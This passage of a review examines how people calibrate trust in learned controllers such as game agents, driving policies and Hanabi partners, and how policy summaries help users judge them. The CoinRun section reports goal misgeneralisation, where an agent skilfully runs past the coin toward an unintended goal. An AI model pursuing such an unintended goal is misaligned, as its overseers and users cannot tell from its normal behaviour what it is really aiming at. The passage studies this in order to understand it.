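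The effect of removing enemies is less clear. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that their own Amidar agent played significantly worse on average with one enemy removed, and worse still with more removed. They concluded that the agent was using the enemies to decide what to do next. This is plausible, because an agent that has memorised a route can keep its place by watching enemies that move on a timetable. But when Witty and colleagues trained an agent on games with enemies missing, it earned only 14% of the normal reward. This is odd, since fewer enemies should make the game easier, and it means that a low score in those games does not by itself show that an agent generalises badly. The results for crossed segments and new starting positions are better evidence of brittleness.

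The agent's action values would not have shown anyone that it was about to fail. These predictions of future reward were about right on average in the normal game, but in the altered games they were consistently higher than the reward the agent went on to earn.

### Tactics that observers imagined

Druce and colleagues write that, before the change, the agent seemed to hide until enemies had passed or to dodge onto a nearby level of the board. They say this can lead an observer into "hallucinating" that the agent has learned complex tactics, which is one reason they built an interface to expose its weakness. Their claim about observers is an impression, and they did not measure how many viewers made the mistake.

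It is easy to mistake a learned controller's skilled behavior for understanding, because in people the two usually go together. A person who hides from five enemies knows what an enemy is and will hide from four just as well. An agent can make the same moves at the same moments because those moves earned points in training. As long as the game stays the same, a viewer can't tell from the agent's play whether it knows what an enemy is.

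Researchers have made similar inferences about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it, and a popular explanation is that they have learned to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested some of the evidence for this using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. One map strongly highlighted the area around a tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the same pattern should appear when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks using *Toybox* (2019), a set of modifiable Atari games, and in another test mirrored the ball and paddle too. The pattern did not appear around the tunnel in its new position.

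This removes one reason for believing that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't prove that the agent never does, because the test examined the saliency maps and not where the ball went. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. If specialists accept such explanations without testing them, a passenger is unlikely to be more careful.

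### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

Anyone could see the Amidar agent fail, because it stood still. But a controller can also keep all its skill in a new situation and use it to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. This can happen when two goals coincide throughout training, so that pursuing either one earns the same reward.

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still cleared the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned something closer to going right.

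Watching the agent on the original levels could not have revealed this, because it would have behaved the same way there with either goal. A viewer could rightly have trusted the agent's jumping while misunderstanding its purpose. A car could have the same fault if, throughout its training, there was always a vehicle ahead that stopped at red lights. It might learn to stop when that vehicle stops, and passengers would see nothing wrong until it reached a red light with no one in front.

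### Does broader training solve the problem?

These agents may have failed because their training was so narrow. Training from only one starting position doesn't reward an agent for learning to play from others, so more varied training should make it less brittle.

Witty and colleagues found some support for this. They trained an agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each game, so it encountered many more positions. It beat the original agent in every condition, and scored almost twice as much in all the altered games. Simply training for longer did not help, and slightly reduced performance in the altered games.

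If a change has cut an agent's reward to a tenth, doubling what remains brings it back to only a fifth of the original. Varied training also helps mainly with the features that vary. The CoinRun agent trained on many levels with different layouts and learned to handle unfamiliar ones, but the coin's position never varied in training, and the agent went wrong when the coin was moved. Engineers therefore have to anticipate which differences will matter, or collect training data so varied that it covers them by chance.

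Driving offers some more recent evidence, from cars that have moved into new cities. Waymo reports between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in each of the five cities where it had driven the most by June 2026. Its benchmark for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If the car's ability had depended on the details of one city, its record should have been much worse in some of the others. These are the company's own figures, but Teoh and colleagues also found a lower crash rate when they judged for themselves which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas. (They had to rely on the company for its mileage.)

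These results are evidence against the idea that learned driving must be as brittle as the Amidar agent. But the new cities were less unfamiliar to the cars than a moved starting position was to the agent, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also began with easier streets in San Francisco. A study cited by Scanlon and colleagues found that early testing there was in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, and that after the commercial launch the mix of streets was more than 30% riskier than average. So the results show that the cars can drive well in a new place after engineers have prepared for it.

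Crash statistics also describe the whole system, including its maps and sensors, so they cannot show how well a learned policy would generalise by itself. They cannot isolate the effect of a single change either, which the Amidar experiments could. Some driving conditions are missing from the data. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so neither a passenger's 100 faultless rides in Phoenix nor the fleet's 271 million miles can show how the car would drive in a snowstorm.

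## How does trust form and change with experience?

A passenger's own rides change her initial trust in a controller, even though they are weak evidence of how often it fails.

### Before the first drive

In 2019, researchers at Ulm University published two driving-simulator experiments that tracked people's trust in an automated car from before their first contact with it through a motorway drive. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 on a shortened version of Jian's scale. Before any driving, the average rating was 4.59 in the first experiment and 4.85 in the second, both above the midpoint of 4. After two practice drives, the averages were 4.96 and 5.26. The practice in the first experiment included a malfunction, so an early failure doesn't necessarily keep trust from rising.

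Psychologists call the expectation that a machine will work almost flawlessly a "perfect automation schema". Telling people who start with this expectation about a car's weaknesses might lower their trust. In the second experiment, the researchers told about half of the 47 participants that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and let them experience such a stop during practice. Trust after practice was 5.19 in this half and 5.33 in the other, not a significant difference. But an experiment of this size could easily have missed a real drop of a third of a point.

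General attitudes are harder to connect with what people do at the wheel. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, tested 30 men aged 18 to 26 who had never used driver assistance. The men filled in a trust questionnaire once, before driving. They then completed 20 trials each of fully automated, manual and partly automated driving, in that order, on a desktop simulator. In five trials of each automated block, the automation failed to handle a real hazard, so the driver had to brake.

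Participants' initial trust did not reliably predict how their gaze, hazard detection or reaction time differed between the two automated blocks. However, with 30 people, only correlations above about 0.36 would reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Participants who trusted other people more trusted the automation less beforehand, and their braking was delayed more in partly automated driving, relative to manual driving. Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency", but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis (p = 0.035) and would need to be replicated before it could guide car design.

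The instructions may have mattered more. In the fully automated block, participants were told that the system would handle all the driving, which was false in a quarter of the trials. In the partly automated block, they had to keep their hands on the wheel and monitor the system. Tang and colleagues measured how well participants distinguished hazards from harmless trials when braking, using d′, a statistic that is 0 for someone who brakes at random. It was 0.28 in the fully automated block and 0.81 in the partly automated one. A driver with no bias towards or against braking would score 0.28 by braking at 56% of hazards and 44% of harmless trials, and 0.81 by braking at 66% and 34%. Even participants who had to monitor the system were therefore not very good at telling when to intervene.

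It isn't clear that the instructions caused this difference. The fully automated block always came first and used a different display, and participants lost points for braking needlessly only in the partly automated block. After allowing for practice, participants took about 1.1 seconds longer to brake in either automated block than in the manual one. Some of that delay may be the time they took to decide whether to brake, a decision they hardly had to make in the manual block because they braked in every trial.

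### A malfunction and a quick recovery

The Ulm experiments can show how trust changes after a failure, which Tang and colleagues' study can't because it asked about trust only once. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while riding in a simulated Level 3 car that overtook other vehicles by itself. The simulation paused after each of seven overtakes so that they could rate their trust. For 16 participants, a malfunction replaced the fourth overtake. The car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The second experiment repeated this, but only some participants received the advance warning about glare.

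| Group | Before the malfunction | Straight after | After more driving | Late in the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction (15) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction without advance warning (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction with advance warning (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

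In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.63 after the malfunction and returned to its previous level one overtake later. Trust also fell slightly at the same point, by 0.11, in the group without a malfunction. The researchers suspect this was because they asked more questions at that point, which may have made people more critical. Late in the drive, trust no longer differed significantly between the two groups.

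Drivers who were warned in advance barely reacted to the malfunction, and the researchers conclude that the warning protected their trust. However, their evidence is limited. The drop in trust was statistically significant among the 11 drivers who weren't warned and not among the 12 who were, but this doesn't show that the two groups differed, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference.

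They also studied takeover requests, in which a Level 3 car hands control back because it has reached a limit of its design. The first request lowered average trust from about 5.5 to 5.3, but trust recovered by the next overtake. A second request near the end of the drive lowered it again, and it had not recovered by the last rating. The drivers had only one more stretch of automated driving before that rating, so it is unclear whether the loss would have lasted. These drops are a little odd, since a car that correctly hands over at its limits has given the driver some reason to trust it more.

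The researchers describe these changes as trust calibration, but the experiments never established a success rate for the car, so they can't show whether trust moved to the right level. Drivers who had just learned that the car could malfunction ended up trusting it more than they had before the malfunction. This may have been justified, since the car detected its own fault and stopped safely. But the drivers may have concluded that even the car's failures were harmless, which would be dangerous if it later failed to detect a fault.

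### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a simple model of how trust moves from one experience to the next. It keeps two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones, and takes trust to be the good share:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a weight s to the total a, and each failure adds a weight f to the total b. The two totals define a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it narrows as the totals grow, so the model also represents how settled a person's trust is.

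Suppose a passenger starts with a = 4 and b = 1, as if she had already seen four successes and one failure. Her trust is 4/5, or 0.80. Ten successes of weight 1 bring it to 14/15, or 0.93. If a failure then counts five times as much as a success, her trust falls to 14/20, or 0.70. To get back to 0.93, she needs another 70 successes, because 84/90 is the same fraction as 14/15. If the failure had counted only as much as one success, her trust would have fallen to 0.88, and 14 successes would have restored it. In general, with a and b taken just before the failure, full recovery takes this many successes:

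n = (a × f) / (b × s)

A longer record of successes makes the drop in trust smaller but full recovery slower. After 200 successes instead of 10, the passenger's trust is 0.995, and the same heavy failure lowers it only to 0.97. But she then needs 1,020 more successes to return to 0.995.

Researchers often report that failures affect trust more than successes do. In the model, some of this asymmetry arises even when failures and successes have equal weight. When trust is 14/15, one more success raises it by less than half a percentage point, while a failure lowers it by nearly 6 points. The failure is more informative because the passenger didn't expect it. The passenger is biased only if failures have more weight than successes (f > s).

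If the controller succeeds at a constant rate r, trust eventually settles at:

(r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If successes and failures carry equal weight, the passenger's trust settles at r, the controller's success rate, so she ends up perfectly calibrated. If failures count five times as much as successes, her trust in a controller that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 64%, and further experience won't raise it. The gap shrinks as failures become rarer. At a success rate of 99%, her trust settles at 95%.

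Before the first failure, a rider can trust a controller too much. A controller that succeeds on 90% of rides has a 35% chance of completing ten rides without a failure. After those ten successes, her trust would be 0.93, slightly above the true success rate of 0.90. One failure would then lower it to 0.70, 20 points too low.

### Does the model fit what people report?

Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who had flown four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones raised alerts that were correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The experimenters set these rates, and the drones were not learned controllers. Each person reported their trust after each of 100 trials.

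To predict one person's reports, the model took typical starting totals and weights from the other 38 people. It adjusted them to fit that person's first ten reports, then received a new report every tenth trial. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model based on Lee and Moray's 1992 work and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a later model. For most participants, failures carried more weight than successes.

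The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage. OPTIMo was built to use the person's behaviour as well as the robot's performance, but Guo and Yang removed the behaviour so that all three models had the same inputs. Some of the model's accuracy also came from the regular trust reports. When it received one only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Most people's trust settled after the early trials, so repeating each person's last report might have predicted trust quite well, but Guo and Yang didn't test that.

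Averages hide the people whom the model doesn't describe at all. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, while the trust of "oscillators" kept swinging up and down. The "disbelievers", four of the 39 participants, almost always reported trust near the bottom of the scale, whatever the drones did. More experience would not have calibrated their trust, even with a perfect controller.

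The Ulm experiments fit the model less well. Trust there was above the midpoint of the scale before the malfunction, so in the model a is larger than b. By the formula for recovery, a single success could then restore trust fully only if a failure counted for less than a success. Yet the drone participants mostly gave failures more weight. The Ulm drivers may not have seen the malfunction as much of a failure, since the car stopped safely. Or they may have counted one overtake as more than one success, because the car also drove for some distance without trouble. Unlike a drone alert, which is plainly right or wrong, a drive has no natural unit of success, so someone applying the model to cars has to decide whether to count minutes, manoeuvres or whole journeys, and that choice changes every prediction.

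Guo and Yang list further assumptions of their model that may not hold for a learned controller. One is that the robot's ability stays constant, but a software update may change a car's ability overnight. Another is that the person sees straight away whether the robot succeeded, but a passenger who doesn't notice that her car passed too close to a cyclist will count the manoeuvre as a success.

For calibration, the model's largest gap is that it has a single trust value. A success in ordinary traffic raises trust in roadworks too, so the trust it describes has no resolution. Keeping separate totals for each kind of situation would fix this, but the weight on failures would then exaggerate the differences between situations. Anna's controller succeeds in 99% of ordinary situations and 81% of roadworks. A passenger who keeps separate totals and counts each failure five times would settle at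 95% and 46%, a difference of 49 points instead of the actual 18. She would be right to trust the controller less in roadworks, but she would trust it far too little there.

### Partners in a card game

Experiments with the card game Hanabi suggest that trust depends on more than the successes and failures discussed so far. In Hanabi, players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They work together to build five piles of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25, and may communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. Players therefore have to guess why their partner gave a particular hint, and hope that their partner guesses just as well about the hints they give.

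In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two AI partners, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, while Other-Play was trained with reinforcement learning to cooperate with partners it had not trained with. Both were the best of their kind at the time.

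Participants' scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly. But when they compared the two partners at the end, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

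Participants reported lower trust in the learned partner only when they compared the two partners directly. When they rated each partner after every game, their responses to "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between the two. Their ratings of teamwork and comfort did differ, mostly because experienced players disliked Other-Play, while novices rated the two partners much alike.

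This is undertrust if measured by score alone. However, a partner's contribution in Hanabi depends on whether the human can understand its moves, so its trustworthiness depends partly on who it is playing with. Other-Play sometimes ignored hints in ways that players couldn't understand ("I gave him information and he just throws it away"), and some gave up trying to work with it. Experienced players have more expectations that a strange partner can violate. If they can't tell which of its moves to build on, their wariness isn't simply a mistake, even when the final score is good.

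Later learned agents did better. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 241 people, each of whom played with two. Learned agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork. In its basic form, this method teaches an agent to act on what the game reveals instead of on private conventions that only its training partners would understand. The 2021 result therefore applied to one learned agent, not to learning in general. Even for that agent, the difference was less clear in the 2025 study, where SmartBot and a version of Other-Play received comparable ratings. Siu and colleagues say that this largely supports the earlier work, which seems to overstate the agreement, given how clearly the 2021 participants had preferred SmartBot.

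The choice of training partner can also make a learned agent's behaviour more familiar to people. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used a learned Hanabi agent that had trained with a rule-based agent whose rules came from human play.

In the 2025 study, the score that a person and an agent achieved together correlated only weakly with the person's rating (0.35, or 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded). Obvious blunders seem to have mattered a good deal. Participants could press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after an agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. Such moves were rare when the agents played each other, at little more than 1% for the agents that made them most often.

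Judging a controller by its visible mistakes works poorly if its serious mistakes are hard to see, and it can also count against a good move that looks bad. Siu and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like an error at first but proved decisive. They suggest training such moves out of cooperative agents or explaining them in advance. Training them out would probably make an agent more popular, but it would improve calibration only if the moves were mistakes or if making the agent more predictable helped people know when to rely on it.

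### Estimating trust while the controller runs

A controller might try to detect and correct trust that has drifted far from its performance. It can't ask the driver to fill in a questionnaire every few minutes, so it has to infer trust from other evidence. *TIP* (2023) describes several approaches besides OPTIMo, including one that classifies people as trusting or distrusting from brain activity and the skin's electrical response. Once fitted to a person, Guo and Yang's model can estimate trust from only the machine's record of successes and failures, although occasional reports of trust from that person make it more accurate.

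Inference from behaviour can work as follows. Suppose a car approaches roadworks, where it is weak, and its software gives even odds that the driver overtrusts it there. Suppose also that overtrusting drivers look away for several seconds on 60% of such approaches and well-calibrated drivers on 20%. (These numbers are invented.) If the driver looks away, the probability that she overtrusts the car rises to:

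(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If she does the same at the next roadworks, and the two glances are independent, it rises to 0.90. The car could then sound a chime and tell her to watch the road. If a driver instead keeps taking over in situations that the car handles well, the car could show the driver how often it has succeeded in them.

The timing of the prompt matters as much as its content. A general warning that the car makes mistakes lowers trust everywhere, including where trust was already too low. A warning just before the roadworks can lower trust there without lowering it elsewhere, which improves resolution. But if the car warns too readily, the driver will learn to ignore the warnings, as operators did with the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described.

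But behaviour is an imperfect sign of trust, and different measures of it can give different results. Between Tang and colleagues' two automated blocks, the changes in drivers' gaze, hazard detection and reaction time were almost unrelated, with correlations no larger than 0.14. A system that tracked gaze would have picked out different drivers from one that timed their braking.

A system that estimates a user's trust must also decide how to use that estimate. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes that a robot should consider its teammate's trust when deciding how to act, and draws on Guo and Yang's model to estimate that trust. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot that detects an unexpected drop in trust could try to regain it. This helps only if the drop was undeserved. If the robot has just given someone the wrong medicine, regaining her trust would make her calibration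 worse.

To avoid this, the system needs good estimates of both its own trustworthiness and the user's trust. A general benchmark score, such as the one Ding and colleagues used, is not enough, because a car would need an estimate of how well it drives in the particular situation ahead. A learned controller's estimate may be least accurate when it matters most. The Amidar agent overestimated its reward in the altered games where it failed, and a car with the same fault would not warn its driver.

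## Does showing selected behaviour help users tell better policies from worse?

A car's makers could show its driver beforehand how it behaves in the situations that matter, instead of waiting for the car to estimate her trust. A hundred rides to work may include very few of those situations. A *policy summary* is a small set of states or short clips chosen to show how a policy behaves. Most studies of summaries test whether viewers can pick the better of two policies. Only a few have tested whether viewers learn where a given policy is weak, which matters more to a supervisor.

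### Choosing what to show

To make a summary, a designer runs the policy in a simulator, records the states it passes through, and scores each one for importance. Many high-scoring states are nearly identical, so the designer groups similar ones into clusters and shows one from each.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, observe that in most states a controller's choice of action hardly matters. A car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without much effect on the trip. But if the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once. This is a *critical state*, one in which the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. The paper gives two formulas for finding such states.

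One formula needs only the policy. Many policies give each action a probability and then draw one at random. The *entropy* of these probabilities, written H, is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and rises as the probabilities even out. A state s is critical if the entropy there is below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

The other formula uses action values. A state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average action:

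max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The left side is what the controller expects to lose by picking an action at random instead of taking the best one. Here are invented figures for a car with four actions:

| | Empty road | Lorry braking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each action | 25% each | Brake 97%, the others 1% each |
| Entropy | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Value of braking | 58 | 50 |
| Value of keeping speed | 60 | −150 |
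| Value of moving left | 59 | 10 |
| Value of moving right | 59 | −110 |
| Best value minus average value | 60 − 59 = 1 | 50 − (−50) = 100 |

With thresholds of 1 bit and 20 points, both formulas pick out the braking lorry and ignore the empty road.

The entropy formula fails for many ordinary policies because reinforcement learning often produces a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, even when another would do just as well. Every state then looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards the policy for acting randomly, so that it acts purposefully only where doing so improves its results. They still found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy could raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

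For their driving study, they ran each policy for 10,000 steps and kept the 10% of states with the largest gaps. They grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters by similarity in the network's internal features, and showed people the most critical state from each cluster.

The scores come from the controller's own estimates. If a car has never learned that red lights matter, its action values at a red light will be close together, and no red light will appear in the summary. Huang and colleagues want users to draw conclusions from such gaps. When a situation seems critical to the user, she should leave the car in control if she has seen it handle a similar one, and take over if the summary showed nothing similar. Following this rule would give her good resolution, but she would have to notice that a situation was missing and decide whether the car had not learned that it mattered or ten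 pictures were too few to include it.

A summary drawn from ordinary runs also can't show how the controller behaves in conditions it never encountered. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that instead starts clips from states chosen to show what the policy would do if conditions changed after training.

### Would viewers notice a missing state?

Huang and colleagues' first study used Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They recruited 72 people online and divided them into six groups. Five groups each saw a different set of supposedly critical states, which the researchers had built by hand so that each set contained at most one kind of error. One set was correct, one left out a critical state, two included a state that was not critical, and one showed the paddle making the wrong move. The sixth group saw no states and read only that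 the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then said whether they would take over in each of six positions, two of which were critical.

People who saw the wrong move trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it, and were more inclined to think it needed their help than those who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001 for each rating). Neither leaving out a critical state nor adding a non-critical one significantly changed any of these ratings. People who saw either of these errors tended to take over more often in the two critical positions, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

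So viewers made little use of the clue that the takeover rule depends on. With only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Huang and colleagues also suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. But almost half of those who saw the correct set still chose to take over in a critical position, although they had just seen the policy handle a similar one, so the participants were not generally trusting.

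### Two policies on a highway

The second study used real learned policies, which steered a car past slower traffic in a simulator viewed from above. Policy A, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed once per 700 steps on average. Policy B, trained for 3,000, crashed once per 640 steps and failed in a few simple situations that A could handle. Both drove far worse than any car on today's roads, partly because they could only steer and often had no way to avoid a crash.

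Sixty people saw both policies. One group saw each policy's ten critical states, another watched each policy drive for a minute, and a third saw each policy act in random states. All participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to take control in each of nine situations, seven of them critical. Participants only stated their intentions and never had to take over from a moving car.

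Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from B than from A (p = 0.001). The difference between the policies depended significantly on what people had seen (p = 0.005 for the interaction). Trust ratings showed the same pattern, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.1). The takeover result is stronger, but it comes from a single pair of policies and seven situations that the researchers chose.

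People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the comparison groups to take over from either policy, including the worse one. Huang and colleagues conclude that critical states both raise trust and help people calibrate it, but their results support the first claim better than the second.

Policy B is known to fail in at least two of the seven critical situations. A well-calibrated supervisor would take over in those two and leave B alone wherever it copes. If viewers of critical states became less inclined to take over where B copes, and only there, their calibration improved. If they also became less inclined to take over in the two situations where B fails, they overtrusted it there. The statistical test combined all seven situations, so it can't separate good takeovers from needless ones, which is also the problem with counting David's and Ella's takeovers.

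How much more people should have trusted A than B is also debatable. People who saw random states rated the two about the same, which Huang and colleagues describe as incorrectly calibrated trust. But B crashed only about 9% more often than A, so someone who trusted them almost equally overall would have been nearly right. Trust should have differed in the simple situations that only A could handle. Seeing the critical states did help people tell the policies apart, but the study does not show that people trusted either policy by the right amount.

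### Choosing a Pac-Man player

A still picture of a critical state leaves out what led up to it and what happened next. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used short clips instead, rather like a reel of a footballer's best and worst moments. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, scores a state by the gap between the best and the worst action:

importance = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

For the car behind the lorry, this difference is 50 − (−150) = 200, compared with 2 on the empty road. Over 50 games, the algorithm keeps the five most important moments found so far, replacing the least important whenever it finds a more important one. Each clip runs for 40 steps, ten of them after the important moment. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so a less important moment can keep its place if it shows something different.

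This measure of importance works badly if a disastrous action is always available. If the car could swerve into a barrier at any time, and doing so had a value of −1,000, the gap on an empty road would be 1,060. Amir and Amir acknowledge the problem, and some later work instead subtracts the second-best value from the best. That gives 40 for the lorry and 1 for the empty road, but it would give 0 for a state in which two actions were equally good and all the others led to a crash.

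Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. The agents were simple even for 2018: they valued moves using seven hand-made features of the game. In the first experiment, 40 people compared the agents two at a time and chose which should play for them, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone compared each pair three times, once each with HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first few clips from each agent's play. The first few clips imitate what people see when they watch an agent until they run out of time.

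People chose correctly least often when they watched the first few clips. HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 12 compared with those clips, enough to turn 50% correct into 92%, and by 2.4 compared with random clips, enough to turn 50% into 70%. The first few clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and people expected it to be caught. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS again did better than random clips, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better still when people compared the two weaker agents.

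Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, found much the same with neural-network agents that had learned Pac-Man from the pixels on the screen. Their 133 participants chose between agents trained for different rewards, one of which had learned only to collect power pills. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips chose the higher-scoring agent more often than those who saw randomly sampled clips. (Adding saliency maps to the clips had mixed results.)

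Huber and colleagues treat these choices as a measure of appropriate trust, but someone can rank two agents correctly and still overtrust both. Clips chosen for their importance are particularly bad at showing how often an agent fails. An agent caught in one clip out of five might be caught in every game or in one game out of fifty. In the second Pac-Man experiment, participants often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which the weakest agent was eaten. They were right that it was the weaker agent, but they couldn't tell from the clip how much weaker it was. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also convey how likely each situation is, which would help with this.

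People's confidence did not reliably rise with their accuracy. In the second experiment, people made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realise how much a short summary leaves out, so a poor one can seem sufficient.

### Showing where two policies disagree

Separate summaries can be a bad way to compare two good policies. The same states may rank as most important for both, and the policies may act identically in them, so the clips look alike even if the policies differ elsewhere. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) instead look for states where the two policies choose different actions.

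The algorithm lets one agent, the leader, play the game and checks at every step what the other agent would have done. When the two differ, it lets the second agent take over for a few steps and records where it ends up. It then returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader resumes play. Afterwards the agents swap roles, since each tends to reach different parts of the game.

Many disagreements don't matter because they lead to similar outcomes. One car may overtake a lorry on the left and another on the right, but both end up in front of it. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how far apart the outcomes are. It puts both agents' action values on a scale from 0 to 1, adds together their valuations of each final state, and takes the difference between the two sums. If the agents value the leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the other agent's at 0.3 and 0.4, the disagreement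 scores 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. The two ways of overtaking would score close to 0.

Amitai and Amir tested this with Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The best of their three agents scored about 110,000 points, and the other two scored 50,000 and 55,000. Seventy-four people saw either disagreement clips or a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary for each agent, and tried to choose the better agent in each of three pairs. Disagreement clips led to significantly more correct choices for all three pairs. In the HIGHLIGHTS group, some people rejected the best agent because it looked "very indecisive", probably because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

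The results for driving were weaker. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary for simulated cars trained to prefer different things, such as speed or distance from other vehicles, and judged which car showed more of each trait. Disagreement clips did significantly better for one pair of cars, but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, HIGHLIGHTS did somewhat better on one question, but not significantly. The kind of summary made no significant difference to people's confidence or satisfaction in either experiment, although it made a large difference to their accuracy in Frogger.

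Showing clips of where two policies disagree suits someone choosing between two cars better than someone about to supervise one of them. If both policies would run the same red light, the clips leave it out because the policies agree there.

### After an update

A user may also have to decide whether a new version of a controller is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and an agent in a gridworld. The agent earned points for blue and green balls, lost points for red balls and lava, and lost a small amount for each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then searched a small bank of policies trained in advance and proposed the one that best matched the corrections.

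One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the update. One saw them on the board where participants had given their corrections, one on a random board, and one on a board where the two policies' scores differed most, a method Solomon and colleagues call *salient contrast*. In the group that received only a notice, 65% of updates raised the agent's average score over 18 boards, so a participant who assumed that feedback always helps would often have been wrong.

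When an update made the agent worse on average, 72.7% of judgments were correct after contrasting clips, but only 42.0% after a replay of the same board. Most people who saw the replay accepted a change for the worse, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. When an update made the agent better on average, people who saw contrasting clips still judged slightly more accurately than those who saw the replay, which suggests that the clips didn't make people suspicious of all updates.

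When an update helped, 89.8% of people who saw the replay judged correctly whether the agent had improved on the board shown, compared with 77.7% of people who saw contrasting clips. But the replay misled people about the other boards. A car company might mislead drivers in the same way by replaying a junction that they had complained about. The replay would show that the car now handles the junction, but not whether the update had made it worse at roundabouts.

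Replays let harmful updates through, but satisfaction ratings did not reveal this. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was 4.98 after replays, 4.90 after contrasting clips and 4.61 after random boards, with no significant differences. People rated replays higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A company that chose its demonstrations by customer ratings would therefore have no reason to drop replays.

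A serious weakness of the method is that the system used the correct scoring rule to find the board with the greatest contrast, so it could already have worked out which policy was better and told the user. People often give feedback because nobody has managed to write down the correct scoring rule. With a poor scoring rule, the system might choose a board on which the difference hardly matters to the user.

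Even with the correct rule, the most striking board may be unrepresentative. Suppose an update scores 1 point more on each of 17 boards and 10 points less on an eighteenth. Its total is 7 points higher, but the clip with the greatest contrast would show the one board where it does worse. The user would learn about a real weakness and might reject a good update because of it. Showing the average score beside the clip would help her decide.

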